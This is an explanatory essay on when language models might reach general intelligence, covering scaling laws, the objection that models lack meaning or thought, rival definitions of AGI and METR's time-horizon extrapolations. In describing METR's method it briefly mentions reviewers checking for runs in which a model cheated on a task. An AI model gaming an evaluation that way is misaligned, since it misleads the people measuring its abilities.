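# When language models might reach artificial general intelligence, and whether meaning and thought are needed first

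## The forecasts and the objection to them

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive work, though forecasters set different thresholds for it. Most current forecasts concern language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and its competitors. A language model is a neural network, a large web of simple calculating units, that first learns to predict text. Published dates for AGI range from the late 2020s to after 2050. Musser reports in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that OpenAI said AGI may have arrived or become imminent with its model Astra, released on September 3, 2026, while other researchers hold that today's systems do not yet qualify. Some critics argue that no language model will ever qualify, because these systems do not mean anything by their words or do not think. Whether that argument weakens the forecasts depends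 on how the models work and on exactly what each side claims.

### How a language model is made

Developers train a language model on an enormous collection of text, much of it from the internet. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) describes how software splits this text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks, and how the model represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers. Given the words "The milk has gone", the model assigns a probability to every token that might follow, with a fairly high probability for "off" or "sour" and a very low one for "Tuesday". The training program compares these predictions with the token that actually came next and adjusts the model's parameters, the strengths of the connections between its units, so that the right token becomes slightly more probable in that context. After a great many such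 adjustments, words that occur in similar contexts have similar vectors, even though nobody has given the model definitions of them.

This first stage, pre-training, runs on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. It produces what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls a base model. Developers then refine this model by training it on chosen examples and by reinforcement learning, in which the model produces an answer and the training program rewards or penalises it. The reward sometimes reflects what human raters prefer, and in mathematics and programming it can come from an automatic check of whether the answer is correct. Developers also train models to write out intermediate steps before answering, which takes more computation when the model is used and has brought large gains on hard problems.

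Models take in images in a similar way to text. A model can learn from pairs of pictures and captions, so that it gives a photograph of a milk carton and the phrase "a carton of milk" similar vectors. Finally, developers build what engineers call an agent by connecting the model to tools such as a web browser, a memory or a computer interface, and adding software that lets it plan and act over many steps.

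Many of the arguments about meaning were about text-only models, which differ from current systems that handle images and operate a computer. The *International AI Safety Report* also finds that earlier improvements came largely from bigger models and more data, while recent ones have come increasingly from the later stages of training and from extra computation during use, so the term "scaling" covers more in 2026 than it did in 2020.

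### Scaling laws

The case for extrapolation began with a regularity in pre-training. Researchers measure a model's prediction error by its loss: the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next. Lower is better, and a perfect predictor would score zero. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters and found that the loss fell along a smooth curve as they added parameters, data or computation. For parameters, with plenty of data, the curve is

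L(N) = (N₀ / N)^0.076

where N is the number of parameters and N₀ is a constant. This is a power law: multiplying N by a fixed factor always multiplies the loss by a fixed factor. Doubling N multiplies it by 2^−0.076, or about 0.95. Take a model with a loss of 3.0, which corresponds to giving the right token a probability of about 5 percent. Twice the parameters would bring the loss down to 2.85 and the probability up to about 5.8 percent.

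That is a small improvement for a doubling, and the curve for computation is even flatter. Its exponent is about 0.050, so ten times the computation cuts the loss by about 11 percent, and halving the loss would take about a million times the computation. The steadiness of the trend impressed people. Kaplan and colleagues saw no sign of it bending at the upper end of their range, although they noted that it must flatten before the loss reaches zero.

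Later researchers built that flattening into the formula. *Scaling Laws for Linear Complexity Language Models* (2024) recounts that they added a constant, giving L(X) = ε + (X₀ / X)^α, where X can be parameters, data or computation. The constant ε is a floor, which can be read as the part of text that nobody could predict, such as whether a given writer will choose "off" or "sour". Only the loss above the floor shrinks with scale. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, adds that the slope can differ between experimental regimes and that the law is a local empirical model that no theorem guarantees everywhere. Extending it far past the measured range is therefore uncertain, though it has worked well so far.

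Even a scaling law that held forever would not give a date for AGI, because it predicts loss, which does not measure intelligence. Loss is averaged over every token, so it can fall because a model has improved at spelling brand names or at following a proof. Its absolute value depends partly on how the software splits text into tokens. It also covers only pre-training, so it leaves out what reinforcement learning and tools add. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) call the relationship between such measurable quantities and general intelligence unclear.

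One reply to this has some merit. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that predicting the next word is an unusual task because doing it well requires considerable knowledge of the world. A model will be better at continuing "She smelled the milk and" if it has learned what people do with sour milk. So as a model's loss falls, its knowledge probably grows. But nobody can tell from the curve how low the loss must be before a system can run a laboratory or do a company's accounts.

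### Two patterns of reasoning

To make a scaling-based forecast, a forecaster takes a quantity that has been growing regularly, chooses a level that would amount to AGI, and extends the trend to find when the quantity will reach that level. The quantity may be computation, a test score or the length of the tasks that models can complete. If it doubles every year and now stands at one thirty-second of the threshold, the forecast is five years. The forecaster estimates the growth rate from data, but chooses the threshold and assumes that the growth rate will last.

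The objection has a different shape:

1. General intelligence requires meaning or thought.
2. Language models lack it.
3. More scale will not supply it.

If all three hold, scaling language models will not produce AGI, however straight the line on the chart.

Authors usually defend only part of this. In *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2024) reconstructs one common version: language models lack senses, genuine thought requires senses, and therefore language models lack genuine thought. Chalmers rejects the second premise. Even if he is wrong and the argument succeeds, it shows only that language models lack genuine thought. A conclusion about AGI needs the further premise that a system without genuine thought could not do the work AGI is supposed to do.

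Some critics do make that further claim. The computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, whom Chalmers quotes, wrote in 2020 that a system trained only on the form of language "would fail a sufficiently sensitive test". That is a prediction about performance, so test results can count against it. The psychologists Brenden Lake and Gregory Murphy wrote in 2023 that word meaning "must be grounded in perception and action", which on its face is a claim about what meaning is. A system might lack that grounding and still do a skilled person's job. Only the first kind of claim counts against a forecast that defines AGI by what a system can do, unless someone shows that the missing meaning leads to failures.

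### Meaning, grounding, embodiment, understanding and thought

Writers on both sides use these five words interchangeably, and an argument about one is often mistaken for an argument about another. Suppose someone opens the fridge and says, "The milk has gone off."

The meaning of the remark is what it conveys about the world, namely that this milk has spoiled. A French speaker could convey the same thing with different sounds.

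Grounding is whatever connects the word "milk" to the white liquid in the carton. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad illustrated the problem of grounding words in 1990 by imagining someone who knows no language and tries to learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Each word is defined only by other Chinese words, so the learner never connects any of them to the things they stand for. Coelho Mollo and Millière find five notions of grounding in the literature and argue that the central one is reference, the link between an internal state and the thing it is about.

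Embodiment is a stronger requirement. It means having a body that can, for example, smell the milk and pour it down the sink. But a person with no sense of smell who learns about the milk from someone else still refers to it. Coelho Mollo and Millière go further and argue that a body is neither necessary nor sufficient for this sort of reference.

Understanding is the least clear of the five, because people use the word in two ways. It can mean a capacity to perform. Someone who understands the remark keeps the milk out of the tea, expects it to curdle and perhaps goes to the shop. A text-only model that gives the right advice about these things shows at least part of that capacity. Understanding can also mean an inner condition, some grasp of the situation that lies behind the good advice. The advice alone does not show that a model has this grasp, and neither does grounding. A spoilage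 sensor in the fridge door is reliably connected to the state of the milk, but few people would say it understands anything.

Lastly, thought need not involve speech. The person at the fridge may silently judge that the milk is off and wonder whether the shop is still open. Chalmers takes judging as his central case and argues that a being with no senses could do it, about arithmetic for instance, though it would only partly grasp sensory concepts such as *red*. The same presumably applies to the smell of sour milk. On his view, a lack of senses limits what a system can think about but does not by itself rule out thought.

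Showing that a model has no body does not by itself show that its words refer to nothing, and neither finding would show that it cannot do the shopping list.

### Who disagrees, and about what

Sarma and colleagues offer a useful summary of the positions, but it is better as a guide to who believes what than as independent evidence for any date. They say that language models did most of the drafting, while they directed, checked and revised it, and that the work is a synthesis of published material, not a systematic review.

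They call those who expect present methods to be enough "scaling maximalists". "Paradigm shift advocates" accept that AGI may come within decades but think something has to change first, and they disagree widely about how much.

| Position | Does the trend continue? | Does it lead to AGI? | Implied date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling maximalists | Yes | Yes, with incremental improvements | Late 2020s to early 2030s |
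| Paradigm shift advocates, nearer end | Yes | Only with targeted changes in architecture | Mid-2030s to 2040s |
| Paradigm shift advocates, sceptical end | No, deep learning meets fundamental limits | No, a new paradigm has to come first | 2050s or later |

Another group, the "economic skeptics", doubt that AGI-level systems would transform the economy quickly, though they may agree with anyone in the table about when such systems will exist.

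The two middle columns reflect what Sarma and colleagues call "arguably the central disagreement in AGI forecasting". They divide it into two questions: whether scaling will keep producing gains, and whether those gains will ever add up to general intelligence.

Doubts that these trends will continue mostly concern limited resources and how earlier trends ended. Sarma and colleagues cite estimates that language models will use up the stock of good public human-written text between 2026 and 2032, and whether machine-generated text can replace it remains open. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued from history in an October 2025 lecture, which R&D World reported alongside the much more optimistic view of OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Marcus said that scaling laws are "empirical observations, like Moore's Law", and that "Moore's Law ran out", referring to the long run of doublings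 in the number of transistors on a chip.

The objection from meaning and thought is almost entirely about whether current trends lead to AGI, so it could be correct even if every trend continues as before. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, is the clearest case in the RAND report. He holds that language models of the present type cannot reach human-level intelligence because they lack world models (internal representations of how things are and how they change), sensory grounding and the capacity to plan. Yet in 2024 he said that human-level AI would take "several years if not a decade", with a real chance of much longer. Someone can therefore accept the whole objection and still expect AGI fairly soon, by another route. A stronger version of the objection would rule out even that route for the maximalists, since it holds that current systems could not invent the architecture that would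 replace them.

Sarma and colleagues note that both camps expect benchmark scores to rise, so higher scores alone will not settle the dispute. The researchers would look instead at training runs costing $10 billion or more, and at whether the resulting models can handle new kinds of problem, cause and effect, and long, multi-step tasks. The study they cite for such failures is from 2024, so it is weak evidence about the models of 2026.

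Judging a forecast starts with its definition of AGI, because that determines whether the objection can affect the date. The next step is to check whether the date comes from extending a trend or from the opinions of experts, forecasters and executives. The arguments about grounding and thought then need to be tested, first on their own terms and then against what the models have done. Only arguments that pass both tests should change the estimate.

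## Settling what counts as general intelligence

The definition of AGI alone can move a forecast by years or decades. Suppose, for illustration, that machines could do 40 percent of all paid tasks better than people in 2026 and gained another five percentage points every year. They would reach half of the tasks in 2028, 90 percent in 2036 and all of them in 2038. Forecasters who agreed on these figures could still publish dates ten years apart if one defined AGI as doing half of all paid tasks better than people and another as doing all of them. The real gap could easily be wider, since the last few tasks may be much harder to automate than the first.

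### Finding the definition behind a date

News reports often give the year forecast for general intelligence but not the definition, so readers may have to look in the survey question, the forecasting website's rules or a footnote. The wording should show which tasks count, especially whether physical work does. It should also show whether the machine has to match a typical worker or the best in the field, whether one system has to do everything, and how much it may cost to run.

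The reader also needs to know which event the forecaster is predicting. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capable system first exists, when ordinary products use it, and when it measurably affects the economy. They point out that a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right. Some forecasters predict the economic effect itself and use the term "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes society at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

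Probably the best-known definition is in OpenAI's 2018 charter, where AGI means "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". "Most" is ambiguous, because it could mean most kinds of task, most hours worked or most wages paid, and the work of builders, nurses and cooks makes up a larger share by some of these measures than by others. The charter also doesn't specify which humans the systems have to outperform. "Highly autonomous" is clearer, since it seems to rule out a system that needs somebody to check every step.

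*Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) presents OpenAI's definition alongside Google's, which is "AI that's at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks". The word "cognitive" excludes most of the work that builders and cooks do, and "at least as capable" means that AI only has to match humans.

Companies also have a financial stake in how AGI is defined. Fletcher and Khan cite leaked documents in which Microsoft and OpenAI made $100 billion in profits from ChatGPT a condition of declaring AGI. A company could earn that much by selling a moderately useful product to enough people, so the figure is a poor guide to intelligence. OpenAI may now care less about the term. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) describes new principles from its chief executive, Sam Altman, that put less weight on AGI than the charter did.

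### One survey, two dates

Surveys of researchers use more careful wording, but the dates respondents give still depend on that wording. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) questioned 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023. They asked some about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They told respondents to ignore tasks where being human is the point, such as jury service, and to consider feasibility, not adoption.

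They asked others about the full automation of labour, which arrives when unaided machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. They gave the same instructions about jury service and feasibility.

The combined forecast gave a 50 percent chance of HLMI by 2047, but a 50 percent chance of full automation only by 2116. This gap is surprising because a job consists largely of tasks, so machines that could do every task should be able to do every job, or nearly every job. The gap was smaller for a 10 percent chance, which the forecast put at 2027 for HLMI and 2037 for full automation.

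Grace and colleagues call the gap surprising and do not know what caused it. Only the HLMI question included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. The people asked about full automation had first given dates for truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and had named a job they expected to be among the last to be automated. Thinking about real jobs may have made them more cautious. They may also not have thought of physical work until they read the word "occupation", or may have assumed, despite being told otherwise, that employers had to have adopted the machines.

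Quoting 2047 on its own is misleading, because nobody can say which of the two dates better reflects what the researchers believe. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines* finds that the HLMI figures have been reported far more widely, and combines both sets of answers into a single estimate.

### The same initials with a lower bar

The abbreviation HLMI can mislead because surveys define it differently. In a survey published in 2016, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom used it for machines that can "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". A machine that equalled the typical worker in 60 percent of professions, at twice the cost, would meet that definition but fall far short of the one that Grace and colleagues used. A third survey, *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), used HLMI to mean "human-level machine intelligence", which it defined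 as machines collectively being able to do more than 90 percent of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them in 2019.

Specialists also confuse these definitions. In one chapter, Sarma and colleagues attach Müller and Bostrom's wording to the 2047 date, although they give the right definition elsewhere. A reader who relied on their summary would think the surveyed researchers had given 2047 for a much easier target. Sarma and colleagues also describe full automation of labour as requiring economic deployment, which the survey told respondents to leave aside.

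The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which the Forecasting Research Institute surveys regularly, has one of the most precise definitions in use. According to *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), AGI is a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile, judged by 2025 performance, on at least 90 percent of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that job.
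- It costs at most five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

If a lawyer charges $500 for a piece of work, the panel's definition allows the system to cost up to $2,500 for the same work, while the HLMI definition requires it to cost less than $500. The panel's definition is easier to meet on cost and leaves out physical work, but it compares the machine with a very good professional, and a system that falls short in even one occupation does not count as AGI. The standard is fixed at 2025, so it does not rise as people's own work improves.

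The panellists' median date of 2050 is for something slightly different, the year in which more than half of the panel will agree that such a system exists, assuming this happens before 2100. A footnote in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* defines AGI differently, as a commercial system that beats top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. That version has no cost limit and a higher standard of comparison than the fuller definition, which is the one the published dates use.

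### The two Metaculus questions

On forecasting websites, where users earn points for accurate predictions, someone eventually has to rule on whether AGI has arrived, so the question needs conditions that people can check. Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised, tested* is the easier of two such questions. Metaculus later renamed the target "weakly general AI", so old references to its "AGI" date may mean this question. The harder question concerns the "first general AI system", and Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested* copies its rules for a prediction market. Under each question, a single system has to meet all four conditions.

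| | Easier question | Harder question |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Reliably pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize | Reliably pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test with text, images and audio |
| Language and knowledge | Score at least 90 percent on a robust Winograd schema test | Average at least 90 percent on a large set of questions from many subjects |
| Mathematics or programming | Reach the 75th percentile of students on the SAT mathematics section, from images of the pages, with fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data | Solve at least 90 percent of interview-level problems in the APPS programming test with its first answer |
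| Acting | Learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and explore all 24 rooms within 100 hours of play | Assemble a 1:8 model of a Ferrari 312 T4, or something equivalent, from written instructions, when given suitable robot hardware |

In a Turing test, human judges converse with a hidden partner and try to work out whether it is a machine. The test is "adversarial" if the judges try hard to expose a machine. A Winograd schema is a sentence with a pronoun that readers can only interpret using common knowledge. In "The jug would not fit in the fridge because it was too tall", a reader has to know something about jugs and fridges to tell which one "it" refers to.

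Both questions also require the system to be "unified", so that it can, for example, explain its reasoning on an exam problem or report its progress while it plays a game. Metaculus says this requirement is meant to exclude a bundle of specialised programs wired together, and is not really meant to test introspection.

A public demonstration can settle either question, as can a confident, credible statement from the developers that their system meets the criteria. If the result of the easier question is disputed, its author and two AI experts vote on it, while a vote by such a committee is enough by itself to settle the harder question.

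A question's conditions can change while people are forecasting. Manifold's copy of the harder question requires an average of 90 percent and at least 75 percent in every subject. A March 2026 copy preserved in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* keeps only the average. A model that averaged 95 percent but scored 60 percent in one subject would pass only under the newer rule. So a chart covering several years may combine forecasts made under different conditions.

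Sarma and colleagues think forecasting platforms probably give earlier dates than surveys because the platforms' conditions are narrow enough to check, while the surveys use broader definitions. That seems right for the easier question, which is close to a list of tests. The model car task instead makes dates later, because a system could do most office work before it could assemble the car.

### How researchers define intelligence

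Researchers usually want a definition that explains what intelligence is, and most of their proposals were never meant to produce a date. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter offered the most general one in 2007. They defined the "universal intelligence" of an agent, which here means anything that receives observations and chooses actions, by a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

The agent is π, and each μ is an environment it might face, such as a game or a maze. V is the total reward, on a scale from 0 to 1, that the agent can expect to earn in that environment. K measures the environment's complexity as the length in bits of the shortest computer program that could simulate it. The formula adds up the rewards over every computable environment and gives more weight to simple ones. Full reward in an environment whose shortest program is 3 bits long adds 1/8 to the agent's score, while full reward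 in one whose shortest program is 10 bits long adds 1/1,024. Since there are infinitely many environments, an agent needs to do well in a great variety of them to score highly.

This definition does not require meaning, thought or a body, because only the rewards count. It also cannot be used to date the arrival of AGI. No program can calculate K for every environment, so nobody can work out the exact score of any real system, and Legg and Hutter set no score at which general intelligence begins. Fletcher and Khan add that the definition leaves out the resource limits that any real system works under.

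In 2019 François Chollet objected to measuring intelligence by skill. Developers can make a system skilled at a task, he argued, by supplying enough training data or by building in the solution. He proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it already knows and how much practice it gets. If two programs start with the same knowledge and learn to play a new card game equally well, but one needs ten games and the other ten million, the first is more intelligent by this measure. Chollet designed the ARC-AGI puzzles to test this ability. Pei Wang similarly defined intelligence that year as the capacity to adapt to an environment while working with insufficient knowledge and resources.

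Chollet's definition depends on how a system acquired its abilities, which a test of finished skill cannot show. This partly aligns it with the critics of language models, although it does not mention meaning or require thought in the sense of inner experience.

Google DeepMind's Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues gave up the idea of one threshold in 2023. They rate a system separately for its generality and for its performance, which rises through five levels:

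- Emerging: as good as an unskilled person, or somewhat better.
- Competent: at least as good as the median skilled adult.
- Expert: at least at the 90th percentile of skilled adults.
- Virtuoso: at least at the 99th percentile.
- Superhuman: better than everyone.

"Levels of AGI" classifies ChatGPT as "emerging AGI". It defines AGI by capabilities rather than the processes behind them, so a system could qualify without a body or humanlike understanding. Fletcher and Khan find this useful but note that somebody still has to choose which tasks to test. A forecaster who cites this framework and predicts "AGI by 2030" should say which level they mean.

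*A Definition of AGI*, published in 2025 by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, comes closest to providing a test score for AGI. They define AGI as AI that matches the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and draw their list of abilities from Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a widely used account of how human mental abilities group together. The list has ten domains, each worth 10 percent of the total score: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, reasoning about new problems, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing and speed. GPT-4 scored 27 percent and GPT-5 scored 57 percent. Sarma and colleagues single out long-term memory as a critical weakness of such systems.

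This definition requires sight and hearing but no limbs, and it tests understanding only through performance. It weights every domain equally, though nothing in the theory shows that speed matters as much as reasoning. An average can also hide a crippling gap. A system with full marks in nine domains and none in storing memories would score 90 percent, although an employee who forgot each day's work overnight would soon lose the job. The theory also describes how abilities vary among people, and nobody has shown that a machine's abilities divide up in the same way, so a test that measures general ability in a person may measure something narrower in a model. Fletcher and Khan similarly object that human intelligence tests reduce many kinds of competence to one number, and that AI tests mostly pose well-specified problems, while real life is full of conflicting aims and missing information.

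Most of the increase from 27 to 57 percent probably reflects real improvement. But two scores are too few to predict the year in which models will reach 100 percent, especially if the remaining gains depend on a kind of memory that the models lack.

### GPT-6 Astra against the definitions

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, one of the strongest models of late 2026, shows how much the answer depends on the question.

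| Definition | Does it require a body? | Does it require meaning or thought? | Does Astra meet it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | Only if physical work is needed to make up "most" | No | Undecided |
| HLMI, Grace and colleagues | Implied by "every task" | No | No |
| Full automation of labour | Implied by "all occupations" | No | No |
| HLMI, Müller and Bostrom | Probably, for some professions | No | Undecided |
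| Longitudinal Expert AI Panel | No | No | Very probably not |
| Easier Metaculus question | No | Only as performance | Undecided |
| Harder Metaculus question | Yes, robotic skill | Only as performance | Not without the robotics |
| Legg and Hutter | No | No | No threshold to meet |
| Chollet | No | No, but the way it learns matters | No threshold to meet |
| Google DeepMind's levels | No | Explicitly not | "Emerging", and perhaps higher |
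| Hendrycks and colleagues | No, but sight and hearing | Only as performance | Undecided |

Neither HLMI nor full automation has been achieved. Both concern machines in general, so a robot could do the work that Astra cannot. But one of the tasks in the 2023 survey was to install the electrical wiring in a new house, and no machine can yet replace an electrician from start to finish. The combined forecast put that task 17 years away.

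The expert panel's definition leaves electricians out, but it requires Astra to beat a 90th-percentile professional in every office job. There is some evidence that Astra does not. Ben Goertzel, who helped establish AGI as a research field, told Musser that he had been using Astra and that it only did things he could do himself, but faster. That is one person's impression, and speed has economic value. Still, one clear exception would be enough to show that Astra fails the panel's definition. It would leave open whether Astra meets the charter's definition, which requires only "most" work. To settle the matter, researchers would have to compare Astra, working unsupervised, with people on a representative sample of paid work.

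Astra might fail to meet the terms of the easier Metaculus question even if it answered every SAT question correctly. A model trained on much of the internet has probably seen more than ten SAT exams, which could break the rule about training data. OpenAI's remark that AGI may have arrived would not resolve the harder question, because the developers would have to state credibly that the system meets all four conditions, including the one about the model car.

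### Claims that AGI has already arrived

Some people think AGI has existed for several years. Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig of Stanford University argued in a 2023 essay that the language models of the time qualified because they could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. In Musser's article, Agüera y Arcas distinguishes generality from level of ability. He considers a pocket calculator superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general despite being barely articulate. He calls language "AGI-complete", meaning that mastering it gives a machine access to an open-ended range of other tasks. People work differently, since patients who have lost their speech to brain damage can still do mathematics or play chess. Agüera y Arcas replies that language and reasoning are not so cleanly separated in language models.

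His argument makes a good case that these systems are general. But he deliberately leaves out the level of skill, so his argument doesn't establish when machines will be able to do skilled jobs. In early 2026, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks also argued, in a *Nature* comment, that AGI already exists. Their claim, too, conflicts with a forecast of 2050 only if "AGI" means the same thing in both.

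Others have more practical reasons for saying that AGI is here. Fletcher and Khan report that court filings in the dispute between Elon Musk and OpenAI include the claim that GPT-4 and its close successors had already achieved a form of AGI. They also report that Daniela Amodei, the president of Anthropic, has suggested that leading models may have reached a kind of AGI, on the ground that Anthropic's model Claude programs about as well as the company's best engineers. That would be remarkable, but programming is only one occupation, and the expert panel's definition requires the same level of performance in all the others.

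Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, uses one of the least demanding definitions of AGI. R&D World reports that he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that AGI had been achieved, by which he meant an AI agent that creates an app worth a billion dollars before it fades away. He put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero. He therefore seems to accept that this kind of AGI cannot do everything people do at work, so his claim is compatible with a late date for HLMI.

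In the same article, OpenAI's Greg Brockman says he is "70 to 80%" of the way to believing that AGI has arrived or is close. He expects it within a couple of years, though it will still be "jagged", meaning excellent at some things and poor at others. The choice of definition matters more for a jagged system, because it can pass a test of average performance, or of "most" tasks, long before it passes one that requires competence in every task.

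The dispute over Astra follows the same lines. Goertzel thinks it still lacks a creative spark. Joscha Bach of the California Institute for Machine Consciousness objects to today's systems in general. He told Musser that a truly intelligent system would be more compact and would learn and reason better despite having read far less than people have. He is applying Chollet's standard rather than OpenAI's. Bach could be right that these models learn inefficiently even if Astra outperforms people at most paid work. Marcus doubts that AGI is the right goal at present. According to R&D World, he prefers specialised systems such as AlphaFold 3, which only predicts the structure of proteins.

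### Whether the definition should include understanding

Almost every definition of general intelligence that forecasters use is behavioural, so a system qualifies by what it can do. If a definition also required inner understanding, the objection that language models lack meaning and thought would bear directly on the forecast date.

The best-known argument for considering a system's internal workings when judging its intelligence comes from the philosopher Ned Block. In 1981 he imagined a machine that stores a sensible reply to every possible stretch of conversation up to a certain length. It would pass a Turing test by looking up each reply, but hardly anyone would call it intelligent. Block concluded that intelligence depends partly on how a system produces its behaviour. Nobody could build the machine, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^470 strings of 100 tokens, and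 the observable universe contains about 10^80 atoms. The example still shows that performing well and being intelligent are different ideas.

This worry also has a more practical version, because every test covers a limited number of situations and people want to know how a system will behave in the rest. A system that does well because it grasps the subject should also succeed in new cases, but one that has memorised similar questions may fail in them. Marcus says that language models are imitators whose users fall for the "Eliza effect", the tendency to credit a program with human-like abilities because it talks well. If he is right, people who define AGI by impressive conversation will declare it too early.

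Nobody has an agreed test for understanding as something separate from performance. People who agreed about everything machines did could therefore still dispute forever whether a forecast of machine understanding had come true. Such a forecast would also miss what most of its users care about, since a machine that does an accountant's work competently will affect accountants whether or not it understands what money is.

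Including understanding in the definition would also decide the main question in advance. Someone who holds that language models can never understand could then conclude that they will never be AGI, whatever they accomplish. That conclusion would follow from the definition alone and would give no reason to expect the models to fail at any particular job.

For a forecast, the case against defining general intelligence by its inner workings is stronger. Researchers who want to explain intelligence may have good reasons to define it that way, but a forecaster needs an event that people can recognise when it happens. Memorised answers are still a serious worry, which a forecaster can address by requiring reliable work on unfamiliar problems, over long periods and without help. This test should also expose the failures that Bender and Koller predicted, if they are real.

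## Extrapolating a date from measured trends

A forecaster who extends a trend to a threshold also has to add time for whatever the measure leaves out, which is easy to forget.

The best-known measure in 2026 is the time horizon, which METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, introduced in March 2025. It is easy to picture because it describes the length of a job. METR publishes its data and code so that others can check the calculation.

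### How METR measures a time horizon

A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. If a model has a 50 percent time horizon of two hours, it should succeed about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The model usually works several times faster. The horizon describes how hard the task is, not how long the model can run unattended.

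METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to do tasks that a program can score automatically. It takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts, so if one person needed an hour and another four hours, the task counts as two hours long. The model then attempts each task six times, using software that gives it tools, and reviewers look for runs in which it cheated. Finally, METR fits a curve to the successes and failures, which can be written as

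p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here p is the probability that the model completes a task that takes people time t. The 50 percent horizon, h, is the value of t at which p is one half, and β sets how quickly p falls as tasks get longer. This is a logistic curve in the logarithm of t.

The 80 percent horizon is the task length at which the same curve passes 80 percent, and it is much shorter than the 50 percent horizon. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a thread on the forum LessWrong, gives METR's original figures for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50 percent and 25 minutes at 80 percent. These figures imply that β is about 0.8 and that GPT-5 would complete roughly a quarter of tasks that take a person eight hours.

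A 50 percent success rate is an average across tasks, and a model may succeed much more often on some than on others. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

The time a task takes a person predicts fairly well whether an AI agent can complete it. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) suggests this is because agents often have the skills for each step but have trouble carrying out many steps in a row, and longer tasks usually have more steps.

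### The trend so far

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that the 50 percent horizon of the leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR (2026) expanded the original set of 170 tasks to 228 and retested several models.

| Model | Released | 50 percent time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
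| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 121 minutes | 74 to 201 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes | 117 to 480 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes | 170 to 729 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | |

The figure for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026). It is not strictly comparable with the others, because in March METR corrected a curve-fitting mistake that had raised the estimates for recent models by up to 20 percent. In May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours.

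The estimated growth rate depends on the start date. METR's January figures give a doubling time of 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. The estimate also depends on which tasks are used. With the old task collection, the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days.

METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on November 20. The researchers added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and found that some capabilities were still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an account in MIT Technology Review. Newsroom America gives the doubling time in METR's earlier chart as four months.

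### Working out a date

Suppose a forecaster decides that a model should be able to do a month's work. At 40 hours a week and 50 weeks a year, a working month is about 167 hours. Starting from the 12 hours of Claude Opus 4.6, the number of doublings needed is

log₂(167 / 12) ≈ 3.8

At 89 days per doubling, that takes 338 days from early February 2026, which leads to January 2027.

An 80 percent success rate is closer to what an employer would want. GPT-5 could handle 25-minute tasks at that rate in August 2025, so reaching 167-hour tasks would take about 8.6 doublings.

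| Doubling time | A month's work at 50 percent success | A month's work at 80 percent success |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | January 2027 | September 2027 |
| Four months | May 2027 | June 2028 |
| Seven months | April 2028 | August 2030 |

The 80 percent column assumes that the 80 percent horizon grows as fast as the 50 percent horizon. METR has found that the two trends are very similar.

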